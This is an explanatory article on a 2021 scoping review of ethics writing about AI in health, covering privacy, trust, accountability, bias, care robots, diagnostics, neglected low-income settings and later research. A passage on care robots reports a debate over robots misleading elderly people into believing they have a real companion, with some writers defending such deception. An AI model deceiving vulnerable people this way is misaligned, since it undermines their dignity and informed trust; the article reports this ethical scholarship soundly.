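# "Artificial intelligence for good health": the 2021 scoping review of the ethics literature by Murphy, Upshur and colleagues

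## What is the review, and how was it carried out?

Murphy, Di Ruggiero and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for good health*, surveyed what scholars, governments, charities and companies had written about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in health. The paper appeared in the journal BMC Medical Ethics, and its nine authors were all based at the University of Toronto. They asked which ethical issues other writers had identified with AI in health, "including from a global health perspective". Privacy, trust, accountability and bias were recurring concerns in the 103 documents they included. Those documents contained little about public health or about the ethics of AI in poorer countries.

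Public health is work on the health of whole populations rather than individual patients, such as disease surveillance and prevention. Global health is research and practice aimed at better and more equal health for people worldwide. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, and the rest are high-income countries (HICs). The review uses a definition of AI from a 2018 House of Lords report: building machines whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human. Much of the concern is about machine learning, in which a program works out its predictions from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A black box is a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

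### What a scoping review can show

A scoping review is a systematic search that maps what people have written on a question and where the gaps are. Reviewers fix their search terms and inclusion rules, then report the work that meets them. These rules distinguish it from a traditional literature review, which, according to *Systematic review or scoping review?* (2018), relies heavily on what its author already knows. It also addresses a broader question than a medical systematic review does. *A scoping review of scoping reviews* (2014) gives the usual reasons for doing a scoping review: to see how much research exists and of what kind, to find gaps, or to judge whether a full systematic review would be worthwhile.

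A scoping review usually doesn't grade the quality of its sources. *Scoping reviews* (2021), a guide to the method, treats such grading as generally unnecessary because the aim is an overview and the sources may be of many kinds, including non-empirical work. This is sensible for ethics, where much of the material consists of arguments and there is no agreed scale for scoring them. But it limits what readers can conclude from the result, because a careful argument counts the same as a careless one. If nearly half of the documents discuss robots that look after old people, a reader learns that ethicists wrote a good deal about such robots, but not whether the robots are more dangerous than a faulty diagnostic program or whether the ethicists were right.

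### Authors and funding

Jennifer Gibson, Erica Di Ruggiero, Ross Upshur and Donald Willison conceived and oversaw the study. Kathleen Murphy was the main writer and worked on the search, screening and analysis. Neha Malhotra, Jia Ce Cai and Nakul Malhotra also worked on the screening and analysis, and Vincci Lui, a health science librarian, built the search strategy for the academic databases. The Jus Innovation Fund of the university's Joint Centre for Bioethics funded the study, supporting the salaries of the trainees Murphy, Cai and the two Malhotras. The authors declared no competing interests.

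Upshur was one of four people who conceived the project. Like the other three, Upshur helped design it, did some of the screening, and commented on the analysis and drafts. The paper doesn't present Upshur's individual views on medical AI, because its findings describe what other people had argued and its recommendations come from all nine authors.

### The search

Every document had to deal with AI, health and ethics. The team calls each document found in a search a record, whatever its form. Lui's search strategy covered eight databases, including MEDLINE and Embase for medicine, CINAHL for nursing, PsycINFO for psychology and the Philosopher's Index for philosophy, and a second librarian checked it. The team set no limit on the age of academic papers. They filtered out animal studies from three of the databases and purely technical papers from another. The last of these searches ran on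 23 April 2018.

The team then searched the grey literature, meaning reports that governments, institutes, charities and companies publish outside academic journals. They finished on 12 September 2018 and accepted only reports from 2015 onward. Their supplementary file *Search Strategy and Results of Grey Literature Search* lists each step. This search was much smaller than the academic one. They screened 50 results from Google Scholar, 45 from an ordinary Google search, and 50 each from two customised search engines, one for think tanks and one for non-governmental organisations. The last of these yielded nothing useful.

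They also searched the websites of 28 organisations. Twelve of the sites, including those of OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute, yielded no records. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, yielded four, and the other fifteen yielded one each. Another 18 candidate documents came from a scan of the field that Gibson had made earlier, almost as many as from all 28 websites.

The choice of those websites matters because a hand-picked list reflects the outlook of the people who pick it. Murphy and colleagues say they drew on their own knowledge and on suggestions from people at a symposium on AI and health in June 2018. Judging by the access dates in the supplementary file, few of the sites probably came from the symposium, because the team had already visited 25 of the 28 by the middle of May. After that, it visited only the sites of the UK government, the British Standards Institution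 and an American technology trade body. The list includes three large consultancies (McKinsey, Deloitte and Accenture) and one organisation based in an LMIC, the Centre for Internet and Society in India. The World Health Organization is not on the list.

The abstract describes the material as published before April 2018, which is roughly true of the academic articles but wrong for some of the grey literature. The 103 records include a code of conduct for health technology that the team took from the UK government's website on 12 September 2018.

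### Screening and coding

The team excluded anything not in English, along with books, book chapters, letters and conference papers that had not been peer reviewed. They also excluded news items, blog posts and magazine pieces from the grey literature, and papers on the ethics of "big data" (very large datasets) that did not explicitly mention AI. The language and big data rules bear on the gaps they later reported.

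Two reviewers independently screened the title and abstract of each academic record. Few grey documents have an abstract, so these were screened by title alone and went on to a full reading if the title touched on at least two of the three concepts. A third reviewer looked at first-round cases where the two disagreed or were unsure, and the team settled these by consensus. Two reviewers then read the full text of the remaining records and also excluded any that treated AI, health or ethics only in passing. This last criterion requires judgement, and the authors give no figure for how often the two reviewers agreed.

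Removing duplicates left 12,722 records, of which the team kept 103, or about one in 124. The grey literature search produced 80 candidates, according to the supplementary file, and 22 of them, more than a quarter, reached the final sample. If the 12,722 records include those 80, the team kept 81 academic articles from about 12,640 records, or fewer than one in 150. One would expect this difference, since the academic records came from broad database queries and the grey literature candidates were a short list of reports that people had already picked as promising.

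The team then charted the records, copying the relevant parts of each into a standard form. The form had fields for the paper's objective, its authors' institutions and country, any stated conflict of interest, the health setting, the type of AI, the ethical issues, any reference to global health, and recommendations. Two team members independently tested the form on 20 records, ten from the academic literature and ten from the grey literature, and the team revised it. After that, one person charted each record, with weekly meetings to check the work. Team members pasted in the original wording with page numbers to avoid losing anything through paraphrase.

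The team carried out a thematic analysis of these forms, labelling passages by their content and then grouping the labels into themes. For instance, they might label a passage about a hacked laboratory database "data breach" and group that label under privacy. They developed the first labels, or codes, from a random sample of ten academic and ten grey records. After several rounds of revision, they applied the codes to all 103 records, adding new ones where the existing codes did not fit.

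Half of the sample used to develop the codes was grey literature, which makes up only about a fifth of the records. Its vocabulary therefore had a disproportionate influence on the initial codes, though the freedom to add codes later will have reduced this. The coders worked from the charted extracts, so they would have missed any ethical point that the person charting a record failed to copy.

### The 103 records

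The make-up of the sample is as follows. The shares are worked out from the paper's counts.

| Group | Records | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed academic articles | 81 | 79% |
| Grey literature | 22 | 21% |
| First author in the United States | 42 | 41% |
| First author in the United Kingdom | 17 | 17% |
| Discusses care robots | 48 | 47% |
| Discusses diagnostics | 36 | 35% |
| Discusses precision medicine | 16 | 16% |

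Of the publications reviewed, 59, or 57%, had first authors in the United States or the United Kingdom. Murphy and colleagues call this the "vast majority", which overstates it. Another 34 had first authors in countries where English is not the main language, even though every text was in English. According to its caption, the review's map excludes three records, two from international organisations and one of unknown origin.

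The oldest records date from 1989, and most appeared between 2014 and 2018. The supplementary *Bibliography of the 103 records included in analysis* shows how mixed the sample is. It includes a 1989 article on legal liability for computer-aided medicine, the House of Lords report, a paper by the Indian technology company Infosys, a study of Google DeepMind's access to British patient data, and technical surveys of machine learning in radiology and neurosurgery in which ethics is one topic among several. Peer review was evidently not strict in every case, since the list also includes a guest editor's introduction to a journal issue. Three publishers account for eight of the 22 grey-literature records: AI Now and the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, have three each, and the Centre for Internet and Society has two.

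The table's last three rows overlap because one record could discuss several uses of AI, as the grey reports often did. Diagnostics here means AI that helps to identify disease. Precision medicine is prevention or treatment tailored to a person's genes and other individual data. The review uses "care robot" to mean an AI-driven robot that helps sick, elderly or disabled people, for example by following spoken commands, fetching objects or moving a patient. The term excludes surgical robots.

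Care robots lead the table partly because philosophers of technology had been arguing about robots in elder care for more than a decade before the search, and a few of them were prolific. Four people account for ten of the 103 records, a large share for a sample of this size. Mark Coeckelbergh is the first author of four, Amanda and Noel Sharkey wrote three between them, and Aimee van Wynsberghe wrote or co-wrote three. The count therefore reflects how long academics had been debating care robots at least as much as how widely robots are used in hospitals and homes.

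The paper's count of records on care robots is also inconsistent. It gives a total of 48, but its comparison of the two literatures gives 39 academic articles and 4 grey literature records, which makes 43. The paper does not explain the difference. A change in definition is unlikely to be the reason, because the comparison covers robotics in general, "particularly" care robotics, and a wider category should give the larger number. The 48 may be a percentage copied by mistake as a count, since 39 is 48% of the 81 academic articles, but nothing in the paper confirms this. If the total is 43, the share falls from 47% to 42%, and care robots still come first.

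The journal received the manuscript on 30 April 2020, two years after the last database search. A preprint of *Artificial Intelligence for Good Health*, a version made public before peer review, went online on 18 May 2020 with the same totals of 12,722 and 103, so peer review did not enlarge the sample. The journal accepted the paper on 20 January 2021 and published it on 15 February 2021, almost three years after the database search. Murphy and colleagues listed the age of the material among the study's limitations.

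## Which ethical problems did the review find in the literature?

Murphy and colleagues found that privacy, trust, accountability and bias were common themes in the writing on every kind of medical AI. They also described narrower disputes about care robots, diagnostics and precision medicine. The discussion at the end of the paper gives their own advice, including that doctors should be able to overrule AI. That recommendation has become harder to apply since 2021.

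### Privacy and security

The privacy concerns in the literature start with the large amounts of personal health information that developers use to train medical AI. Patients may believe they are giving their data for one purpose, but nobody can predict how others will use it later. Removing names gives only partial protection, because phones, robots and the sensors of "smart cities" record people in such detail that someone with access to the data may be able to work out who they are (re-identification). Companies often keep the software in these devices secret, so outsiders have little chance to check it.

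These writers worried most about health data leaking to employers or insurance companies. An insurer that learned of a person's illness could refuse to cover them, and an employer could refuse to hire them. Whole groups could suffer in the same way if the data linked their social or economic position to poor health.

The review's example is a 2016 breach at a diagnostic laboratory in Mumbai. Hackers leaked 35,000 patient records from its database, including patients' HIV status, and many of the patients never heard about it. Murphy and colleagues took the case from a 2018 report on AI in Indian healthcare by the Centre for Internet and Society. Nothing in their account involves AI, and hackers could have done the same to any poorly protected medical database. The case supports the narrower point that large collections of health data are dangerous to keep, and AI gives organisations a reason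 to build more of them.

The records contain few remedies for privacy problems. Some writers wanted patients to know enough about how their data would be used that they could consent or refuse, and one report recommended training engineers in privacy and ethics.

### Trust

Patients will not willingly share their data unless they trust the people who hold it. The review illustrates this with an agreement in which the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals, gave the AI company Google DeepMind identifiable data on 1.6 million patients. The data was for an app that would alert doctors to acute kidney injury. Critics asked why a test of the app needed so much data and why DeepMind should keep it indefinitely. They also objected that the two organisations had gone ahead without adequate patient consent, research approval or consultation with regulators.

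In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law and found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The regulator imposed no fine, and a claim for damages on behalf of the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024. Murphy and colleagues do not mention the ruling, although it came more than three years before their paper. The app applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning, so this case, like the one in Mumbai, is mainly about how data was handled.

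Some doctors also distrusted AI. Physicians in several countries stopped the adoption of IBM's Watson Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, complaining that its advice relied too heavily on American studies and American physicians' expertise and did not account for knowledge and conditions elsewhere. Other doctors were wary of machine learning because they found it hard to understand or explain.

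Some writers feared the opposite, that clinicians would trust a program too readily. In one example, a doctor might accept an AI analysis of brain images even when it was inconclusive.

The proposed remedies were to teach health workers how AI works and to involve its future users in the design. Both might well increase trust, but more trust is only desirable where the system is trustworthy. The physicians who rejected Watson had a specific complaint about its advice, which a course on how AI works would not have resolved. Training would help with both fears if it taught doctors where a particular system tends to fail.

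The records mostly discuss patients' trust and doctors' trust separately. Bottrell (2026), in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust*, suggests that one can affect the other, because patients who distrust AI may come to doubt a doctor who uses it. Bottrell cites a survey in 17 countries in which 61% of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it. The survey concerned AI in general, so the prediction that distrust can spread to doctors is plausible but still needs testing.

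### Accountability and responsibility

If an AI system contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the patient may struggle to find out who is at fault. The system may be a black box, even to the doctor who used it, and the company that owns it may treat its workings as a trade secret, which keeps the evidence for a complaint out of reach. Secrecy is the easier obstacle to remove, since a court or regulator could order the company to open its files, but that would not make a black box understandable.

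Several writers held that clinicians should be responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI, because the law and their profession already require them to decide in the patient's interest. Murphy and colleagues cite seven records for this view. One, the 1989 article on liability for computer-aided medicine, dates from a time when many medical programs followed human-written rules that a doctor could in principle read. The argument is weaker for machine learning, because it is hard to blame doctors for failing to catch an error if, according to much of the same literature, they cannot scrutinise the output.

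Others stressed that manufacturers must ensure their systems are safe, effective and suited to the patients who will use them. The two views are compatible, and the review cites two of the records for both. A few writers wanted companies to monitor their products after sale and to disclose what kind of learning a model uses and whether its results come from training data or from real use. According to this literature, governments are responsible for policy, oversight and ensuring equal access to the technology.

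Writers on care robots asked who would be responsible if a patient died by suicide while in a robot's care, and whether the robot itself could be responsible if it counted as an autonomous agent. Holding the robot responsible would do little for an injured patient or a bereaved family, because a robot has no money to compensate them.

The literature offered few solutions. One report proposed national regulators and a mechanism within the software that would audit black boxes to check that they were "privacy neutral". This mechanism might detect some misuse of data, but it would not determine who should compensate whom. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the literature had not resolved the question of governance.

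### Bias

Bias can enter an AI system through its designers, whose values and prejudices affect their choices. It can also enter through the data, which may be inaccurate, incomplete, or drawn from patients unlike those on whom doctors will use the system. A program trained on data from few patients in some group will tend to make worse predictions about that group, even if its designers had no prejudice. Murphy and colleagues cite 19 records on biased data and nine on biased algorithms.

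Some writers argued, by contrast, that AI could reduce bias in medicine. Doctors are prone to anchoring (holding on to a first impression), recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest cases) and availability bias (overrating whatever comes to mind easily). A program might help them correct for these habits. The same program may still perform badly for patients who were missing from its training data. An average score would hide this, so a fair test has to report accuracy separately for each group of patients.

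The remedies proposed in the reviewed literature are general. Writers suggested building AI systems to reflect current ethical standards in healthcare and involving the public and people from different disciplines in design and use.

### How the themes depend on each other

Murphy and colleagues argue that the four themes are "interdependent and mutually reinforcing", as the Royal Free case illustrates. The hospital trust failed to protect privacy when it shared identifiable records with DeepMind without adequate consent. The arrangement put public trust at risk once people found out about it. Accountability also became an issue because two organisations had taken part. The regulator acted against the hospital trust, which was legally in charge of the data, although DeepMind's access was what had alarmed people. Bias could follow if patients who lose trust withdraw their records and many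 of them belong to one ethnic or age group, because developers would then have less data on that group. Nobody showed that this happened at the Royal Free, but it is a realistic risk for any system that depends on voluntary data.

Murphy, Upshur and colleagues emphasise remedies that help with two problems at once, such as including patients in development, which some writers recommended to build trust and others to reduce bias. They say less about remedies that conflict. For example, to make a system work for a small ethnic group, developers need more data about its members, who may also be the easiest people to re-identify.

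### Care robots

Many writers feared that care robots would replace visits and conversation, leaving old people more isolated and so at greater risk of stress and dementia. Others thought that already isolated people would gain some company and a chance to keep up their social skills. If robots took over routine tasks, human carers might also have more time to talk. Much of this disagreement is about what care providers would do with the time that robots save. Ethical argument alone can't predict whether a nursing home would use that time for conversation or cut its staff.

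The dispute about deception is harder to settle with evidence. Critics said that robots could undermine people's dignity by leading them to believe they had a real carer or companion. Defenders replied that some deception was acceptable if the robot helped people to use and develop their abilities. They also questioned whether good care has to come from a human, since human carers sometimes fail to return affection, which robots can't do either.

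Writers also disagreed about what dignity requires. Some thought robots would support it by helping people to live more independently. Others expected robots to reduce independence because they might be hard to use, override people's choices or make them feel like children. Even when robots do help, people who can do more by themselves may take more risks, and a robot that watches them to prevent accidents intrudes on their privacy.

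Few of the records included first-hand accounts from the people they discussed. Murphy and colleagues cite one exception, in which participants in aged care said they would prefer a robot to a human caregiver despite the concern about deception. This preference counts against the assumption that old people would accept a robot only if nothing better were available, but it doesn't refute the concern about deception, since people can prefer something that misleads them.

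### Diagnostics and precision medicine

The main complaint about diagnostic AI was that it was a black box to health workers. Some writers added that more advanced systems were harder to follow, so a biased result might go unnoticed. They wanted systems that could explain their outputs.

Few writers expected AI to replace physicians completely, and some thought it would make physicians more effective. The more immediate concern was what should happen when a program's output conflicts with the doctor's judgment or the patient's own account. A program might also miss things a doctor would notice in person, such as the patient's manner or home circumstances.

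In precision medicine, data that leave out some groups can lead to inaccurate predictions and unfair consequences for those groups. Writers also asked how accurate AI's predictions from genetic data would be, and who would get to use them.

The review gives more space to gene editing, though it relies on a single report from the Wilson Center. Deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses layered networks, could help scientists find where in the genome an edit would reduce the risk of an inherited disease. The report's concern was that such a model cannot distinguish preventing disease from enhancing a healthy person, for instance by adding muscle or musical ability. This is a weak objection to the model, because the people who request and carry out the edit choose its purpose. Enhancing musical ability was also a remote prospect, since many genes, each with a small effect, influence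 such traits.

### Should doctors be able to overrule AI?

Murphy and colleagues themselves think doctors should stay in control. They say manufacturers should tell doctors where a system's results may not apply, and doctors should use their judgement. Drawing on two earlier articles, they say doctors should keep the authority to override a program "when they have certainty the algorithm outputs are incorrect". They add that "we must not simply defer to AI outputs", because machine learning depends on large amounts of data and can fail on unusual cases, such as an atypical side effect.

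These two pieces of advice conflict in practice. Doctors are often unsure, so a doctor who overrules the program only when certain will follow it in every doubtful case, which comes close to deferring to it. The advice also assumes that doctors will do better than AI in unusual cases.

Recent results make that assumption doubtful. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal Science. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system sees a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the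 case file answers each request, inventing a plausible result if the real patient never had the test. Another model scores the diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, so its lead extended beyond rare diseases.

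Suppose a doctor and the system, with these scores, each diagnose the same 100 complex cases. The system gets 17 wrong. Even if the doctor were right in all 17, the doctor would be right in only 19 of the other 83, so always preferring the doctor's answer would correct 17 errors and introduce 64. Overruling the system improves accuracy only if doctors can identify the cases in which they are more likely than the system to be right. The study didn't test whether they can, because doctors and AI worked separately.

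The simulation also left out some advantages a doctor might have. The questions went to a case file, so there was no frightened or confused patient to observe. Physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would often send such a case to specialists. The study measured diagnosis and did not follow any patient's recovery. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on triage in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with it while physicians assess them independently. That test will use real patients instead of a case file, but it won't show how well doctors choose when to overrule the system.

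Other work from 2026 gives a mixed picture. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still recommends such models only as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a less favourable test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the possible diagnoses. Science Media Centre Spain reports that the researchers called for "very rigorous supervision". They ran the test in 2025, so it does not cover the latest models, and MAI-DxO has a role devoted to keeping a ranked list of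 possible diseases. Still, a doctor may have to act before the final diagnosis is clear, and a poor list could then lead to the wrong tests.

A program can't pay damages or lose a licence, so people and organisations have to be responsible for its mistakes. But the argument for holding only the doctor responsible weakens as the system improves. A doctor may be blamed for following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or for overruling a correct one from a system more accurate than they are. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it can control. Manufacturers should be responsible for disclosing the system's limits and for its accuracy on the kinds of patients they sell it for. Hospitals should be responsible for choosing the system and monitoring its errors, and doctors for the information they enter and for having a sound reason to accept or reject the result.

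Doctors would keep the authority to overrule AI under this arrangement, but they could no longer assume that their own diagnosis was safer. Treatment is different because a correct diagnosis can leave several reasonable options open, and the choice depends partly on which risks and side effects the patient is willing to accept.

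## What did the review find missing, and have the gaps been filled?

Besides the two large gaps, on LMICs and on public health, Murphy and colleagues found little on health equity, the jobs of care workers, the views of patients, or how to regulate medical AI. Researchers have since written a good deal about public health and equity. Work on LMICs has also grown, but people in rich countries still write most of the literature, and there are few studies of AI in use in poorer countries.

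### Low- and middle-income countries

Only six of the 103 records (5.8%) had authors in LMICs. Some records mentioned projects there, such as health screening in rural India, genomics research in China and facial recognition to detect malnutrition in Kenya, but contained little about their ethics. Writers who called AI "global" often meant worldwide investment in research, or innovations under way in HICs.

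The review did include some literature on LMICs. Murphy and colleagues relied heavily on the Centre for Internet and Society's report on India, which is the source of the Mumbai case, the call for national regulators and the idea of automatic black-box audits. Another record, on precision medicine, warned that its cost could leave LMICs behind and that genetic testing might undermine cheap public health measures that already work.

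Ethical advice written for rich countries may not fit poorer ones, partly because the data are different. Health services have no records of people who can't afford care or live too far away to get it, and many low- and middle-income countries have trouble digitising the records they do have. In a report that Murphy and colleagues also cite, the United States Agency for International Development and the Rockefeller Foundation wrote that governments and health workers hesitated to share digital health data for fear that it could be used against them. In the Royal Free case, by contrast, the hospital trust shared patient data too freely.

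### Public health

Only one article discussed the ethics of AI in public health at any length. It covered uses such as monitoring the environment, predicting car crashes and detecting outbreaks of infectious disease, and the main concerns it raised were privacy, bias and black boxes. Other records mentioned outbreak prediction, mental health research or programs that encourage healthy behaviour, but usually in passing.

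Public health has problems of its own, beyond the three concerns that writers had also raised about hospitals. For example, a health department that tracks an outbreak through social media can't easily ask everyone who posted for consent, as a hospital can ask a patient before a scan. Citing an article by Blasimme and Vayena, Murphy and colleagues list consent to this kind of tracking, "nudging" people towards healthier habits, and paternalistic programmes aimed at marginalised groups. They also note a fear that excitement about AI in hospitals will draw money away from proven public health measures.

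### Equity, jobs, patients' voices and regulation

The records contained little about whether AI would widen differences in health within or between countries. But one article warned that unequal access to AI could widen them as more patients use it to manage their own conditions.

Care robots were the most common subject, yet Murphy and colleagues found little mention of the carers who might lose their jobs to them, even though unemployment often harms people's health. Their claim that the focus was "solely" on patients is too strong. They also note that grey literature on robots tended to raise issues such as lost jobs, so the omission was mainly in the academic articles.

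Murphy and colleagues cite only six records that included first-hand accounts from the people whose interests were being discussed. The writers they reviewed wanted companies to be open and AI to be fairly distributed, but rarely explained which laws or agencies would achieve this.

Murphy and colleagues propose two main remedies. They want patients, other users and the wider public to take part in developing AI and in debating its ethics. They also want governance that is "global in scope", because companies and data cross borders while national rules differ. At the time, 38 national and international bodies had or were preparing AI strategies, and no two were the same.

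Participation is a good answer to the lack of patients' voices. It can show that ethicists have misjudged what people want, as with the aged-care participants who preferred a robot, but it doesn't settle who decides when patients, doctors and companies disagree. The proposal for global governance is less developed. Murphy and colleagues don't say which body would make the rules or what would happen to a country that ignored them, and they leave the question of how one mechanism could accommodate different laws and cultures to further research.

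### Did the search rules create the gaps?

Because the team searched only in English, it can't estimate how many papers it missed. The authors concede that they may have undercounted both writers from low- and middle-income countries and work about those countries. They suggest that future reviewers work with the World Health Organization's regional offices to find literature in other languages.

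From the 34 records with first authors in non-English-speaking countries, Murphy, Upshur and colleagues infer that the debate may be reaching only an "Anglo-Saxon" or educated readership. Their search can't support this inference because it was limited to English and would have missed papers in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese.

The review excluded big data papers that did not mention AI, which may have affected its public health finding in a similar way, though the team does not discuss this among the study's limitations. Public health departments work with large datasets, and before 2018 many of the relevant ethical questions came up under the name "big data". WHO's first meeting on the subject, in 2017, was on "Ethics, Big Data and AI", according to Goodman, Reis and colleagues (2023) in *Global health and big data*. A paper on consent to disease tracking through mobile phones could have raised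 the issues that Murphy and colleagues found missing, but the review would have excluded it if it mentioned "big data" and not "AI".

A later review offers a partial test. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, searched two databases for papers in English or French, using either "artificial intelligence" or "big data" as a search term. They included 243 articles, compared with the Toronto team's one. The rule on big data explains only part of the difference. Their last search was in November 2021, more than three years after the Toronto team's, so it picked up much of the writing on COVID-19. They also counted commentaries and editorials, and defined population health broadly enough to include care robots and doctors' workloads.

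To test this properly, someone would need to repeat the 2018 search without the exclusion and count the extra papers on public health. Until then, the most likely reading is that the exclusion made the public health literature look smaller than it was, by an unknown amount. The review still supports the narrower finding that, up to early 2018, English-language writers who explicitly discussed AI in health said little about the ethics of using it on whole populations.

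### Public health since 2018

The articles collected by Couture and colleagues cover much of what had been missing. Some writers argued that health departments may monitor disease without each person's consent, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree, and leaving them out could skew the results. Others replied that using data without consent could weaken trust in the institutions that collect it. Going without consent is easier to justify in an outbreak, when delay can lead to deaths, than for a permanent database with no fixed purpose.

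Equity was another major theme. Many writers feared that privileged groups would get most of the benefits while the burdens fell on others. Some used the term "digital colonialism" for arrangements in which richer countries profit from data or technology at the expense of poorer ones. For example, researchers in a high-income country might analyse data that colleagues in a low- or middle-income country had collected, without giving them credit or control. A system trained in a high-income country might also recommend a treatment that patients elsewhere can't get or afford.

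The articles also discussed jobs. Some writers expected AI to relieve health workers of repetitive tasks, while others feared unemployment, loss of skills and closer surveillance at work. But those who worried about replacement mostly meant doctors and nurses, which leaves much of the original complaint about low-paid carers unanswered.

Couture and colleagues call this literature "mostly speculative" about whether AI will improve health. The evidence since then is more practical. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of artificial intelligence in public health*, reviewed 136 studies from January 2019 to January 2025, of which 76 were observational, 33 were qualitative, and only ten were theoretical or policy articles. The review therefore shows that research on AI in public health has grown, but the 136 studies can't all be counted as new works of ethics.

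Gao and colleagues found that AI helped with tasks such as detecting epidemics early, and that the data it relied on also created risks to privacy and fairness. There were also many studies of public attitudes, which partly fill the gap in patients' voices. Most were one-off surveys, so they can't show how people's views change after they use a system or live through an epidemic.

About 70% of the 136 studies came from high-income countries, even though the search covered two large Chinese databases. This suggests that language alone does not explain the shortage of work from poorer countries, though a search in English and Chinese would miss papers in Spanish, Portuguese or French. Gao and colleagues describe empirical studies in low- and middle-income countries as "extremely limited" and concentrated in a few areas, such as infectious disease surveillance. There was far less evidence on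 chronic disease and mental health.

They also disagree with the Toronto team about governance. They want to move away from universal standards towards rules that respect each community's culture and its control over its own data. The two positions can be partly reconciled. For instance, an international rule could require every manufacturer to disclose which patients a system was trained on, while each country tested the system on its own patients before allowing its use.

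### Who writes about LMICs now?

The largest count is in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025), which examined how 673 English-language papers on hospital AI, published up to December 2023, treated six ethical principles that WHO set out in 2021. By first author, 83% of the papers came from high-income countries, 12% from upper-middle-income countries and 5% from lower-middle-income countries. None came from a low-income country, and only four came from Africa.

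These papers nevertheless discussed equity in depth more often than any other principle, in 49% of cases. So Murphy and colleagues' finding that the literature neglected equity no longer holds for work on hospitals. It is less clear that the discussion has changed how people build AI. Of the 44 papers that developed a specific application, 16 considered equity in depth, and Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that developers often acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice.

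They also cite an analysis by Hilling and colleagues, which found that over 90% of the people who develop AI guidelines are based in high-income countries. This may matter more than who writes the papers, because hospitals and regulators are more likely to act on a guideline than on a journal article.

LMICs account for about 6% of the records in the 2021 review, 17% of the hospital papers up to 2023 and perhaps 30% of the public health studies up to early 2025, but these figures don't establish a trend because they measure different things. The Toronto team counted writing on the ethics of AI across all of health, including grey literature. Ihaddouchen and colleagues left out papers that dealt only with settings outside hospitals, so they would have missed work on village health workers. Gao and colleagues included many studies that were not mainly about ethics, and searched in Chinese as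 well as English. The 90% figure refers to people who write guidelines, not to papers.

Absolute numbers are a little more informative. The 17% in the hospital review amounts to 115 papers, compared with six records in 2018, so researchers in LMICs are publishing more on these questions. But where an author works doesn't reliably show which countries a paper is about. *Developing a Responsible AI Framework for Healthcare in Low Resource Countries* (Neupane and Mishra, 2025) studies Nepal and Ghana, but both authors work at the University of Hull, so a count by first author would credit the paper to the United Kingdom.

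Just over half of their 85 survey respondents were health professionals, and the rest included IT experts, regulators and academics. Sixty-one per cent wanted strict rules for AI, and none wanted it left unregulated. The obstacles they named most often were health workers' poor knowledge of AI (65%), weak infrastructure (58%) and lack of research funding (52%). The abstract also states that 85% saw ethical oversight as a key concern and 72% stressed local governance, but neither figure appears in the results. The sample is small and includes no patients, so it doesn't represent the people who would be diagnosed or treated with AI. The framework the authors propose is a draft that they have not yet tested.

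The review by Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026), *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, is broader. Their team includes researchers in Pakistan, India and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They reviewed 60 sources on AI in poorer health systems: 25 mainly about ethics, 17 about regulation and 18 about putting AI into use. They searched only in English and chose influential works instead of trying to find everything, so the total doesn't indicate the size of the literature.

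Their examples are more useful than their statistics. A model made in a high-income country performed significantly worse in a hospital in Vietnam. In Zambia, cost and the poor telecommunications network were obstacles to a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. The claim that more than 60% of AI models in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) rely on unrepresentative data appears in the abstract and highlights, but the results include no data to support it. The finding that only 7.4% of LMICs had a national AI strategy is from 2022 and probably out of date.

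### What WHO's guidance says

WHO published its first guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021, a few months after the Toronto review. In it, WHO supports using AI in places with few doctors, but warns that systems trained mainly on people in high-income countries "may not perform well" for people elsewhere. ICTworks, a website on technology for development, reprints this passage. WHO also calls for designs that reflect different economic and healthcare settings. The guidance covers jobs too, on which the 2021 review had found little. The Asian Development Bank notes WHO's call to train or retrain millions of health workers if AI automates parts of their work.

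In January 2024 WHO issued further guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. WHO feared that the rapid spread of these models could harm people in lower-income countries, according to Adam (2024) in *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns*. AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be ‘dangerous’* describes one of WHO's examples, in which a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease, and the model might give an answer that suits only a rich country. WHO also insisted that high-income countries and the largest technology companies should not shape the technology by themselves.

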